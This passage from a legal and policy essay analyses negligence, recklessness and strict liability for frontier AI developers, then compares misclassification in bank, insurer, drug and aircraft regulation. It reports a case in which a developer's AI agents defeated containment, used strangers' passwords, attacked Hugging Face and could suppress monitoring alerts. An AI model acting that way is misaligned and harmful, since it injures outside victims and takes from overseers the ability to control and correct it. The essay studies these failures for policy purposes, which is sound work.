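Monitoring may have been a much cheaper precaution. OpenAI had to remove the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack in order to learn what the model could do, but it could have kept a monitor that alerts staff, since an alert doesn't change the model's score. If monitoring cost $100,000 and reduced the chance of a $50 million attack by only 2 percentage points, it would have prevented $1 million in expected harm, ten times its cost. If the real figures were similar, leaving out the monitor was negligent,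 and the gap between its cost and the expected harm may be large enough to make the omission reckless as well.

Recklessness also requires knowledge of the danger, or of facts that would make it obvious. The relevant knowledge is what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the tests continue, and the published evidence does not settle this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, but that is largely irrelevant, because a person can know that conduct is dangerous without knowing what specific harm it will cause.

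| Disputed fact | Version that suggests negligence | Version that suggests recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| What the people who resumed the tests knew | They believed they had repaired an ordinary security flaw | They knew that agents had repeatedly defeated the controls and were organising |
| When OpenAI learned of the 80 losses of control | Mostly from reviewing old records after the attack | Before July, in many cases |
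| Why monitoring was inadequate | Nobody thought of extending the product monitors to internal tests | Someone proposed it, and a manager refused although it was cheap |
| What staff knew about outside victims | Nobody noticed misuse of other people's accounts until later | Staff knew before July that agents were using strangers' passwords |

The last row matters because agents had already used exposed Hugging Face passwords in May, in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. The technical report does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time. If someone did, an attack on an outside company was no longer a remote possibility.

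Recklessness may also be hard to prove because no single employee may have known enough. One team saw agents reach the internet in May, on-call staff learned about the message board in June, and incident leaders dealt with the takeover in July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Many later courts have refused to do this when the law requires a guilty state of mind. A negligence claim avoids this problem because a reasonable company would have passed the warnings on.

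California makes punitive damages even harder to win. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and reckless conduct qualifies only if the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must also have been personally involved in the conduct or approved it. An on-call engineer's decision in June would probably not be enough, but a senior research leader's decision on 7 July might be. What OpenAI has published supports a strong case for negligence, but the case for recklessness depends on internal messages that the attorney general may not yet have.

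### Suits that try to stop development first

Nonprofits filed two suits before California filed its own. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal group, sued in September. On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

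The Public Citizen suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023) that an organisation may be able to meet this condition by spending staff time responding to the practice it objects to. That could give the nonprofits standing to sue, but they would still have to prove that the practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

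The executives' warnings are useful evidence that catastrophe is foreseeable, but much weaker evidence about any particular training run, because someone can believe that AI might one day threaten humanity without believing that next month's model will. Treating a general warning as proof of recklessness would mainly discourage executives from giving warnings. The nonprofits' case would be stronger with evidence about specific models, such as failed containment tests or incidents like those in California's complaint.

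### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that a modified version of negligence should be the main form of liability for frontier AI. He thinks negligence's flexibility suits models that can be used for almost anything, and that it takes better account of benefits the developer doesn't receive.

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to society, but its developer earns only $100 million from it. Even with every reasonable precaution, the model will cause $300 million of harm. Society gains $700 million if the developer releases it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for all the harm and lose $200 million, so it would not release the model. A careful developer would release it under negligence because it would not have to pay for the harm. This argument for negligence is weaker if the developer can charge users more, and negligence leaves the people who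 suffer the $300 million of harm without compensation.

His first change would let people recover for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would largely remove Hugging Face's difficulty recovering for financial loss, because a person who broke into its servers and took its code would be committing a crime.

His second change is a "malfunction doctrine". In product liability law, someone hurt when a new car's brakes suddenly fail can sometimes win without identifying the defect, because brakes do not normally fail that way unless something was wrong with the car. Ramakrishnan would allow a similar inference in negligence claims. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer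 was careless.

This would matter a great deal in practice, because the evidence of carelessness is usually in the developer's own records. Hugging Face could get its case to a jury by showing that OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to explain what precautions it took, though the jury could still decide that OpenAI had been careful.

The analogy with brakes is imperfect, though. Engineers know how to make brakes that rarely fail, so a failure suggests that someone made a mistake, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that never misbehaves. If careful developers also produce models that sometimes hack real systems, as Anthropic's and Meta's experience may indicate, then a hack is weaker evidence of carelessness than a brake failure is. Juries that overlooked this would impose something close to strict liability. A hack is better evidence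 of careless containment than of careless training, since a developer can often prevent harm by isolating or monitoring a model whose behaviour it can't control.

Neither change would remove Ramakrishnan's main worry, that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. California's suit against OpenAI lends this some support. OpenAI had published a detailed report, given outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted records, and later disclosed that agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models were harder to supervise. Boone reports that Bonta cited both later disclosures in his case against the company. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably advise studying such problems less or publishing less about them.

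But the suit also accuses OpenAI of concealing information, and a company that conceals incidents risks a harsher judgement if they become public. Companies have the strongest incentive to keep quiet about dangers that outsiders would probably never discover. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability as the only safeguard "in certain respects perverse".

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, 2027) that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. He worries that some of the worst AI risks may remain after a developer has taken every precaution a court could identify. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining harm, which would give it a reason to invent better precautions or delay a model.

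Strict liability would make the Hugging Face case far simpler, because nobody would need to decide whether the July tests were reasonable or which employee knew what. It would also remove one reason for developers not to look for danger, since their liability would not depend on whether they knew about it. But they would still have some reason to avoid recording a model's behaviour, because the records could help a victim prove causation.

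Compensation alone would not deter developers from risking the worst catastrophes, since nobody can collect after one that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one, even without malice or recklessness. Suppose a way of testing models has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Because the smaller accident has only a one in ten chance of happening, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after it to make the developer bear that expected loss.

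That would be 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that awards more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so courts could not simply adopt the full proposal. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance were 0.01%, the correct award would be $1 billion. No available test can tell the two probabilities apart. The principle is still useful in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim's losses were small compared with the danger the accident revealed.

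Legislators could narrow strict liability so that it does less harm to useful models. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers liable when a model harmed someone who wasn't using it, if the same act by a human would be a tort. Such a rule would cover an attack on Hugging Face and leave disputes between a developer and its customers to contract and negligence law. Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits would still apply to models that harm bystanders despite careful development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has also written a template bill based on strict liability.

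### The case for limiting liability

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked with Ramakrishnan on regulating AI companies, would reduce some developers' exposure to lawsuits. Courts may take years to decide what reasonable care required, and juries in different states may disagree. A developer that cannot predict the answer might withhold a valuable model or make it refuse so many requests that it becomes much less useful.

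In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that government should license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over harm that their customers cause by misusing their models.

This would let developers know before they act whether their conduct counts as negligent, which negligence law does not. The certifying bodies might judge wrongly, since they could compete for business by being lenient, as Bullock expects of the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. If a certified model then helped a criminal shut down a power station, the victims might be unable to recover damages from the developer, the only party with enough money to pay them.

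The protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents acted during the company's own test and no customer misused them. It could still reduce the problem Ramakrishnan identified, because a certifying body could require developers to look for dangerous behaviour and share what they find. A developer that refused to look would then lose its protection from lawsuits.

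## Misclassification under thresholds and prior approval: banks, drugs and aircraft

Regulators of banking, medicine and aviation have classified conduct in advance for decades, and they have a longer record of mistakes than AI regulators. They have let dangerous conduct through and restricted conduct that may have been harmless. They have also built in ways to correct a wrong classification, though some corrections came too late.

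### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, used size to decide which banks needed the closest supervision. Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter standards. They had to hold more assets that they could sell quickly, undergo stress tests (simulations of how they would fare in a severe recession) and plan for their own failure. Regional banks complained of false positives, since many of them only took deposits and made loans but faced rules designed for Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Adjusting for inflation would have raised it only to about $58 billion.

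Congress also let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed used this discretion in 2019, but applied a lighter version to most banks in that range. It had already raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

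In April 2023, Federal Reserve staff published a review in which they blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. They also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had been slow to make it fix the problems they did find. They concluded that the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made supervisors less effective.

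The higher threshold delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but transition periods postponed many of the requirements, and the Fed would not have stress-tested it until 2024. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

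The Federal Reserve also calculated how Silicon Valley Bank would have fared under the old rules, which applied a full liquidity requirement to any bank with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The bank had passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. In February 2023 it would have been about $14 billion short of the required liquid assets. That amount would have covered about a third of the first day's withdrawals, so the old requirement could not have stopped the run once it started. The requirement might have led the bank to hold safer assets years earlier, but the bank might also have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid it.

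Earlier stress tests might not have caught the problem either, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Fortune (2023) quoted the review's concession that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

### The dispute over what went wrong

The Federal Reserve (2023) warned that its staff had written the review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in less than seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate rises. Higher rates did cause the losses, but they affected every bank, and supervisors are supposed to identify the banks that could not withstand them.

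Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that the first review was rushed and narrow, and that the new one is not meant to assign blame. Sceptical senators pointed out in a February letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Bowman had voted for the looser rules, and that several government reviews had called those rules a key contributor to the failures. A June letter from the Senate Banking Committee added that Starling appeared to have close links to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes.

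Starling's initial findings came out in September 2026 and blame a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and decisions being spread among too many people, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. The findings contain little new evidence so far; they reassess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Bowman has nevertheless cited the review when describing how the Fed is restructuring supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

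Both reviews found that supervisors saw serious problems and hesitated, but they give different reasons. In 2023, Fed staff told interviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. Supervisors under that pressure would look risk-averse to an outsider, so Starling's finding doesn't rule out the earlier explanation. Either way, the higher threshold delayed closer supervision. The evidence is weaker that three more years of that supervision would have saved the bank, because supervisors acted slowly once they had the authority.

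The Fed's discretion over banks below $250 billion was meant to catch banks like Silicon Valley Bank. The European Commission has a similar power to classify an AI model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, while the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold can only rise. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a reason to give regulators that discretion, but it also shows that they may not use it in time. The Fed had about twenty people supervising the bank and access to its confidential records. An AI regulator would probably know much less about a model below its threshold.

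Rapid growth could delay requirements under California's SB 53, as it did for the bank. The Fed used average assets over four quarters, and the California law uses a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million to $2 billion during 2026 would not have to publish a safety framework until 2027.

The argument for raising bank thresholds doesn't apply to compute thresholds. Inflation and economic growth push more banks over a fixed dollar figure even if they are no more dangerous than before, so the figure has to rise to keep covering the same kind of bank. Better training methods have the opposite effect on a compute threshold, because they let capable models fall below it. Size is also a more direct measure of danger for a bank than compute is for a model, since a larger bank owes more money to more people when it fails.

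### MetLife and the cost of a label

Size alone could not identify every dangerous financial company, because some of the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis were not banks. Dodd-Frank therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, and let it place a company under the Fed's supervision if "material financial distress" at that company could threaten the country's financial stability. People often call such companies "systemically important".

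The Council told the insurer MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. Over the next year or so, Council staff met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the Council voted nine to one to designate the company. MetLife sued, and a federal district judge cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). The judge could do this only if the Council's decision was arbitrary and capricious, which is normally hard to prove.

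The first problem was that the Council never assessed how likely MetLife was to become distressed. Its 2012 guidance had divided the analysis into six categories, three about how much damage a company's distress would do and three about how vulnerable the company was to distress. When the Council designated MetLife, it assumed the company was already in distress and used all six categories to estimate the damage. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but the Council insisted that it had made no change.

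Collyer also found that the Council had not shown how MetLife's distress would cause serious damage. For example, the Council noted that investors holding $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security "could sustain losses", but did not estimate the losses or explain how they would spread. It had also added up what other companies stood to lose without subtracting $48.7 billion of collateral that protected them.

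Finally, Collyer faulted the Council for not considering cost. The statute required the Council to consider any other "risk-related" factors it thought appropriate. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had ruled that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding that regulation was "appropriate", and Collyer applied the same reasoning. MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could themselves weaken it, which made cost a risk-related factor. The Council replied that it could not calculate the costs yet because the Fed had not written the standards MetLife would have to meet. Collyer rejected this because the Council had called cost irrelevant when it made its decision, rather than postponing the question.

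The Council had not estimated the probability of MetLife's collapse, the resulting loss or the cost of supervision, and a regulator needs all three to apply the cut-off formula. Suppose that the collapse would cost the economy $200 billion, and that supervision costing $500 million a year would prevent it. Supervision is then worthwhile if the chance of collapse exceeds 1 in 400 a year.

The government appealed. FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argues that the statute allows for the uncertainty of financial crises, and that the Council had never committed itself to estimating the likelihood of distress or specific losses. This argument is serious because a regulator that has to prove how likely a rare disaster is will seldom be able to act against one. No appeals court decided the question, because the parties dropped the case in 2018 after a change of administration. The Council added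 requirements to consider both likelihood and cost to its guidance in 2019, and removed them in 2023.

Nobody knows whether MetLife's designation was a false positive. The company has not collapsed since, but a company with a 1 in 400 yearly chance of collapse would probably have survived too. Collyer found that the Council had given bad reasons, not that MetLife was safe. A court can correct a badly reasoned classification without showing where the threshold should be.

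A court would use the same arbitrary-and-capricious test to review an order suspending an AI model under the FRONTIER Act. MetLife's victory suggests that a Commerce Secretary who published criteria and then ignored them could lose, even before a deferential judge. The ruling also gives an agency a reason to publish vague criteria, or none. The comparison is weaker on timing, because the MetLife case took more than a year to reach judgment, while a final order against a model would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. The case also doesn't help a developer classified by the compute threshold alone, because Congress itself would have made that classification. The European Act does let such a developer argue that its model is harmless.

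### The two errors in a drug trial

In the United States, a company must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. It usually has to show that the drug works in clinical trials, which compare patients who receive it with similar patients who do not. Chance can mislead the FDA, because patients on a useless drug may happen to do better than the others, and patients on a good drug may happen to do no better.

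Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without benefiting them. In the terms used for AI rules, such an approval is a false negative, and rejecting a drug that works is a false positive. Statisticians reverse these labels because they use "positive" to mean that the drug appears to work. They call approving a useless drug a false positive, or Type I error, and rejecting one that works a false negative, or Type II error.

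A standard trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing, whatever disease it is for. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be for 25 leading causes of death. They set the harm per patient of rejecting a good drug equal to the severity of the disease, measured from 0 to 1 using American data on deaths and disability. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they used the average severity of side effects from medical treatment, 0.07. They assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working. They also counted the harm of the trial itself, since some participants take a useless drug and a larger trial delays a good one.

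They then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least total harm. For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is

z = D/2 − ln(R)/D

Here z is the pass mark, which is how much better the treated patients must do, measured in standard errors (a measure of chance variation in the result). D is how much better they would do on average if the drug worked, in the same units. R is the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If the two errors are equally harmful, ln(R) is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and a good one.

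For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and D is about 2.8 in the best trial. The pass mark is therefore about 1.4 − 0.8, or 0.6, compared with 1.96 in a standard trial. A useless drug would reach 0.6 by chance more than a quarter of the time.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
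| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The standard 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

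The calculation is sensitive to the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that raising this chance from 50% to 60% raises the best error rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. At that rate, regulators would approve about half of all useless drugs. Using one figure for side effects is also a large simplification, because some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. The general conclusion is more robust than the percentages, since a dying patient with no other treatment has more to gain from an uncertain drug and less to lose.

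The FDA has started to accept other methods. It published draft guidance in January 2026 on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence about the drug. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post about the draft, expresses some disappointment that the first approach the FDA proposes still sets a fixed rate of Type I errors.

An AI company faces a similar choice when it decides how sure it must be that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It would make sense to accept a smaller chance of error for an ability that could cause a pandemic than for one that could enable a cyberattack that shuts down a few websites, but the "cannot rule out" standard is the same for both.

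But the comparison with drugs doesn't justify the high error rates in the table. The patient who might benefit from a new cancer drug also bears most of the risk and can refuse it, whereas people killed by a pathogen that a model helped to design would not have agreed to the risk. The FDA can also estimate its error rates because a trial compares hundreds or thousands of patients, and nobody can run such a trial on catastrophes.

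### Accelerated approval and Makena

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant drugs for serious conditions "accelerated approval" on weaker evidence than usual. The company must show that its drug affects a measure, such as tumour size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. Patients can then use the drug while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, so the drug's classification is in effect provisional.

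Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how prior approval can go wrong. The FDA approved it in 2011, based mainly on a trial of 463 women who had given birth prematurely before. About 36% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of the others. In a follow-up trial of 1,708 women, reported in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

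The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, and the manufacturer requested a hearing, which was held in October 2022, according to The Hospitalist. A panel of outside experts then voted 14 to 1 to take the drug off the market (NPR, *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*, 2023). Approval of Makena and eight generic versions ended on 6 April 2023, according to the FDA's formal notice (2023). The decision came two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, 2023).

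The long delay was partly due to the FDA's inexperience. Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market, because every other manufacturer had withdrawn voluntarily once the agency made its intentions clear. The drug's side effects included blood clots and depression, and FDA staff had concluded that it had no benefit to offset them. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing such drugs and let it require a company to start the follow-up trial before approval.

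Makena stayed on sale during the dispute because its approval had no expiry date. If the approval had ended automatically unless a second trial succeeded, the manufacturer would have had to argue for keeping the drug on sale and had no reason to prolong the process. A safety case with lapse conditions works this way. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a suspended model would return to the market if the government ran out of time or evidence.

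Provisional approval could suit some AI models better than it suits drugs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see how people use it and withdraw it within minutes. OpenAI planned something similar for Astra, opening the model's advanced cyber functions in steps. But provisional approval works only if early mistakes are small enough to correct. It offers little protection against a model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week, and none once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

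### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who check the aircraft on the government's behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Delegation keeps safe aircraft from waiting years for approval, which would be a harmful kind of false positive.

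The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could set it off.

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its consequences. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation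 Committee's investigation found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

Boeing also changed MCAS late in its development so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail about four times as far. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's main certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.

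On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew could not regain control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or about one every three years. The second crash came on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, less than five months after the first, and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and did not let it fly again for twenty months.

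Boeing's employees had checked much of the aircraft for the FAA while the company was racing to compete with Airbus. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. Congress had also been pushing for more delegation. A law signed 24 days before the first crash required the FAA to delegate fully to approved manufacturers unless an inspection or investigation gave it a reason not to.

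The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, limited the FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers. The FAA must now check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it lets a manufacturer judge the compliance of any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command, and about later changes to them. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with them or stop them from speaking to the agency directly.

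The reform reduced the pressure on these employees but did not remove it. In February 2024 a group of experts appointed under the Act reported that Boeing's new structure still left room for managers to retaliate against them. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts. Better design review would not have caught this manufacturing error. The FAA has returned some authority gradually. From 2019 it inspected each new 737 MAX itself before delivery, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume inspecting some aircraft every other week.

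The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, though the developer would still pay them. The most useful part of the 2020 reform for AI is that the FAA has to check certain assumptions itself. Dogwood's safety case estimated that monitors would miss no more than 10% of escapes, and like Boeing's four-second assumption, that estimate had to be right for the whole argument to hold. A government laboratory could test that estimate without repeating all of the developer's work.

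It would be harder to limit how often an AI system may fail, as the FAA does for aircraft. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from decades of records on sensors, motors and pilots, but a verifier examining a new model has few comparable records. Even with its far better data, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after estimating that one would crash every three years.

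## Misclassification under liability: medicine, vaccines and oil drilling

Courts usually classify conduct after someone has been hurt, when they already know what went wrong. They have been both too strict and too lenient, like the regulators of banks, drugs and aircraft.

### Judging a decision after the accident

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge a missing precaution fairly once they know about the accident it would have prevented. They showed 76 Stanford students a slide show about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and flood the land upstream unless an operator raised the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under Hand's formula the city should hire an operator if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

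One group watched a planning hearing held before the city had decided whether to hire a bridge operator. A second group watched a trial in which the city had not hired one, a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter, and the bakery's owner was suing. The witnesses gave almost identical evidence in both versions. Of the 25 students who watched the hearing, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator, but 15 of the 26 who watched the trial (58%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

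A third group watched the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. Of these 25 students, 14 (56%) held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

The gap alone doesn't show which group was wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. The evidence here favours the students at the hearing. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years, or about 8%, and it would flood only if something also blocked the bridge. The experiment had other weaknesses. The students decided alone instead of as a jury, nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case, and a trial may encourage people to assign blame however unlikely they think the flood was.

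Hastie, Schkade and Payne found a similar gap in 1999 among adults eligible for jury service, in a case about a mountain railway. About a third of those who judged the railway before any accident thought it too dangerous to keep running. About two-thirds of those told that a train had derailed and spilled herbicide thought the railway reckless enough to pay punitive damages. In other experiments, hindsight bias grew with the severity of the harm, so it would probably be strongest after an AI catastrophe.

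An outcome can still be legitimate evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for not considering systematically what outcomes reveal about earlier decisions. Suppose jurors think there is an 80% chance that the river floods in one winter out of twenty and a 20% chance that it floods in one out of five, for an average risk of 8% a year. A flood in the first winter makes the two possibilities equally likely and raises the average to 12.5%. The city could not have known about the flood when it decided, so the jurors should still judge it on the 8%. The flood matters more if they doubt the city's account of what it knew. If the city's engineers say they studied the danger carefully and found almost none, an immediate flood is a reason to question how careful they were.

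Stallard and Worthington reported in 1998 that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when the defence lawyer warned jurors in the closing argument against second-guessing the decision. Judges seem to resist the bias on some questions. In a 2011 study of about 900 American judges, those who knew that a police search had found evidence of a crime were no more likely than the others to rule that the police had good reason to search. In earlier experiments, students and potential jurors sympathised less with the person searched when the police had found something. One plausible explanation is that judges could rely on many detailed precedents about what justifies a search.

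No such precedents exist for AI development. A jury deciding whether OpenAI was careless to resume its cyber tests on 7 July would know that an attack followed. A precise safety framework like Alder's would help the jury by letting it compare the company's conduct with a test score and a testing period fixed before the attack.

American company law takes more drastic steps against hindsight. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally won't review whether an honest and informed decision by a company's directors was wise. This protects reasonable gambles that failed, but also some foolish ones.

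### Defensive medicine and safe harbours

Doctors who expect courts to judge them harshly may order tests mainly to protect themselves. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* explains that this practice, known as defensive medicine, is hard to measure because there are few places where some patients can sue and otherwise similar patients cannot.

Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their spouses and children can, and everyone can sue a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) used these differences and the closure of hospitals on military bases to study how liability affects spending on care. When a base hospital closes, soldiers who move to civilian hospitals gain the right to sue, which their families already had. If spending then rises more for the soldiers than for their families, liability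 is a likely reason.

Frakes and Gruber found what they call "suggestive" evidence that military doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The result points to real but modest waste. Lawsuits may still prevent some injuries, since a study of this kind could miss a small rise in rare ones, and military doctors without liability still answer to their superiors.

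Malpractice law produces both false positives and false negatives. Studdert and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims for a study published in 2006. Patients received a payment in 28% of the claims where the reviewers found an injury but no medical error, and received nothing in 27% of those where the reviewers thought an error had caused the injury. Most victims of negligence never file a claim. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom only eight had filed a claim.

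Several American states have considered safe harbours, which protect doctors from liability if they follow an approved clinical guideline. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties use compliance as a defence. They hardly ever raised it, and it had no clear effect on the number of claims. Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 Oregon claims in 2014 and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of them. The protection helps only if a guideline fits the patient and the doctor followed it. Many disputes are about how skilfully someone carried out a treatment that everyone agrees was appropriate.

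But a clear legal standard can change how doctors practise even if it seldom decides a lawsuit. In a 2013 paper, Frakes studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and started judging them by national practice. He found that doctors in those states moved closer to the national average in how often they used various treatments, closing 30% to 50% of the gap, with no change in patients' health.

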